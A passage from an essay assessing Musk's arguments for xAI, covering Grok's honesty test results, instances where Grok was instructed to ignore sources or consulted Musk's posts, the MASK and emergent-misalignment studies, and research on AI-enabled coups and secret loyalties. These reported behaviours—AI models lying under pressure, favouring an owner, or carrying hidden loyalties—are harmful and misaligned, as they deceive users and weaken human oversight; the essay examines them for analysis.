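xAI then improved on exactly this weakness. Artificial Analysis found in March 2026 that Grok 4.20 had reduced the rate to about 22%, the lowest it had recorded. This is the best evidence for Musk's claim, and competitors had good reason to try to match it. But a model can also lower its rate by declining to answer more often, and a low rate of bluffing on factual questions doesn't show that it will be honest when somebody wants it to lie.

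Ren and colleagues (2025) tested honesty separately from accuracy in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first asked a model a neutral question to find out what it believed, then put it in a situation that encouraged it to say something else, such as writing publicity for a company with something to hide. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's stated belief, whether or not that belief was correct. Grok-2 lied in 63% of cases, one of the highest rates. The researchers also found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

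xAI uses this test in its own risk framework. The rate rose from 43% for Grok 4 to 49% for Grok 4.1 when it reasoned before answering, which was only just within xAI's limit.

Musk has also shown how an owner can interfere with truth-seeking. In February 2025, users found that xAI had instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. That July, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on divisive subjects. xAI said it had not intended this and changed the instructions again.

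These incidents show that xAI faces the same temptation that Musk attributes to OpenAI, though they don't show that Grok is usually biased. The owner of an AI presented as truthful has to let it say things he dislikes. xAI deserves some credit for publishing many of Grok's instructions since May 2025, which lets outsiders look for such problems.

### Whether a truth-seeking AI would be safer

Musk reasons that a very intelligent AI would want to keep people around because they are interesting. "Humanity is much more interesting than not humanity," he said in July 2023 (Fortune, 2023). He added that all the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids were probably less interesting.

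The comparison between humanity and an empty planet leaves out too many alternatives. An AI whose goal is to learn as much as possible could use the Earth's resources to build more telescopes and computers, or create new creatures that it found more interesting than people. It might also keep only a few humans, or experiment on them, as scientists who are curious about mice run experiments that harm most of the mice in their laboratories.

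A more basic problem is that knowing the truth does not determine what an AI will do with it. A poisoner needs accurate chemistry as much as a doctor does. If an AI has harmful goals, a better understanding of the world makes it more dangerous, so developers would still have to give it some concern for people.

Musk would rather make an AI curious than program morality into it directly. NBC San Diego reports two of his reasons: somebody has to decide whose morality to use, and an AI with an explicit moral code could invert it. Both worries are reasonable, but choosing curiosity as the highest aim is also a moral decision, and an engineer who does not know how to make an AI reliably kind probably does not know how to make it reliably curious either.

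His case is stronger if "truth-seeking" means honesty towards people. An AI that reports its real beliefs and plans is easier to supervise, because people can ask whether it intends to do something dangerous and correct it first. This would not help much if the AI misunderstood its own motives, but most safety researchers would still much rather work with an honest AI than a deceptive one.

Some experimental evidence also supports his warning about training an AI to deceive. He often refers to HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew after receiving orders to conceal the purpose of their mission. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not tell the user about them. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AI should enslave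 humans.

The experiment used deliberately bad examples, so it doesn't show that ordinary efforts to make a chatbot polite have the same effect. It does give every developer, including xAI, a reason to avoid training on deception. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also want models that don't deceive their users, so Musk didn't need to found another company to get someone working on the problem. He could have paid for independent honesty tests and published the results, which would have put pressure on all the developers without adding another.

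### Whether another developer prevents domination

The best argument for having more AI developers is that they could check one another's power. If only one company had the most capable AI, its leaders could use it to outcompete every other business, influence elections, or break into government computers, and nobody else would have comparable AI to stop them. If several companies had similarly capable AI and one of them tried this, the others could detect the attempt and help a government resist it.

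Researchers at Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined this danger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024). They considered whether Western governments should combine their countries' efforts into one project. This would end the race between Western companies, but it might intensify the race with China. It would also give far more power to whoever controlled the project. Largely for that reason, they tentatively concluded that combining the efforts would be a mistake.

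*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), describes how a small group might use AI to seize power. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that replaced them might not refuse, especially if their makers had trained them to obey particular leaders. Developers could also give a model a secret loyalty that persisted when the army or civil service later used it. One safeguard the researchers propose is to give several independent groups access to the most powerful AI, so that no faction has it to itself.

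Having more developers also gives users a choice. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is too cautious or too left-wing can use Grok, and someone who thinks Grok is unreliable can use Claude. No single company can decide what an AI may say about politics or religion. This is a benefit even if each product has faults.

But the benefit of adding another developer falls quickly as the number of developers grows. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of attempting to seize power, and each of the others has a 70% chance of stopping it. If these chances are independent, the probability of a successful attempt is about 1% with one developer, 0.6% with two and 0.27% with three. Going from five to six reduces it from 0.04% to 0.015%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the case against having only one developer gives much weaker support for adding a sixth.

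The calculation also assumes that a newcomer can stop the leader as well as anyone else could. Musk testified that xAI was "technically a competitor but much, much smaller than OpenAI", according to The Star's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission* (2026). He was comparing market shares, and xAI's computing capacity is very large. Even so, a company whose best model is half a year behind the leader's might not be able to do much to stop it. To be a useful check, xAI would have to stay close to the front, where it would also put the most pressure on its rivals to hurry.

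Some of what Musk offered in 2023 already existed. Anthropic and Meta were competing with his two "heavyweights" before he spoke to Carlson. xAI later let people download Grok-1 and Grok-2 and run them on their own machines, but Meta and others already offered models that could be used this way. Grok's main additions for users were looser content rules, access to posts on X and, by 2026, low prices for its level of ability.

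xAI may have done more for competition by renting out its computers. Its leases to Anthropic and Reflection make the industry less concentrated. But they also give Musk some power over both tenants, and Axios points out that xAI may have to choose between renting its capacity out and using it for its own models.

Musk's own power complicates the argument about power. Along with xAI, he controls rockets, a satellite internet network and a large social network, and in early 2025 he led the Trump administration's effort to cut government staff and spending. A developer with so many other sources of power could be a better check on OpenAI or Google than an ordinary start-up, but it could also be more dangerous if its owner wanted to abuse that power. It was mostly embarrassing when Grok looked up Musk's opinions before answering, but the same deference in an AI with access to weapons or government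 systems would be the kind of loyalty that Davidson and colleagues fear.

OpenAI's founders had this argument with Musk in 2017, when they considered creating a for-profit company. Bloomberg Government reports that he would have held a majority stake and appointed four of the twelve directors, while Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman would have appointed one each. Musk testified that his share was meant to shrink quickly as investors joined. That September, Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and should not create a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. In court, Sutskever said that Musk's push for control "just felt aggressive to me", according to Fortune (2026).

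As Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon, competition can also weaken a developer's ability to refuse a powerful customer, which is another protection against abuse. More suppliers make it harder for one company to dominate a government, but easier for a government to find an AI that will do what it wants. Davidson and colleagues worry about both heads of companies and heads of state, so more competition could reduce the first danger they describe while increasing the second. Common rules on what every supplier must refuse would reduce this conflict.

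### When a cautious newcomer can help

Some newcomers might make the race safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that "cautious public entry" can improve the overall result in some environments. UChicago Harris describes this as a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed, which would offer a safer way to reach AGI and encourage private companies to be more careful.

The second effect in the model is that if a firm convincingly commits itself to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down as well. An ordinary newcomer makes competitors speed up, because they worry that it will win the race. The effect of entry therefore depends on how many companies there are, what the newcomer wants, and whether others believe that it wants this.

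xAI did not have public sponsorship. Its military contracts paid for services and did not make the government responsible for how fast or how safely it developed AI. Its investors put in tens of billions of dollars in the hope of a return. By Musk's own account in court, xAI therefore began with one of the faults he had criticised in OpenAI.

xAI also did not put safety ahead of speed, as it showed by launching Grok 4 without a system card. Even after Grok 4.5 trailed the best models, Musk said he expected to beat them soon. Competitors had no reason to think xAI would ease the pressure on them to move quickly.

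A private company could come closer to the conditions in the model than xAI has by publishing its safety tests in advance, limiting how much of its computing it uses to train larger models, or giving outsiders the power to stop a launch. OpenAI made an unusual commitment of this kind in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shared its values and cared about safety if that project came close to building AGI first. The promise has obvious gaps, since OpenAI would decide whether the other project qualified, but it did address the race directly.

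Public money would not guarantee caution either. A government that feared China or wanted better weapons could tell its project to hurry, and private companies would then face another fast, very well-funded competitor. UChicago Harris mentions Switzerland as pursuing a safety-first public project. Swiss public institutions released an open model called Apertus in September 2025, but it was far less capable than the leading commercial models. A project that far behind gives OpenAI or Google little reason to change plans. To influence them, it would need enough computing power to be a credible competitor and enough independence to still go slowly at that point.
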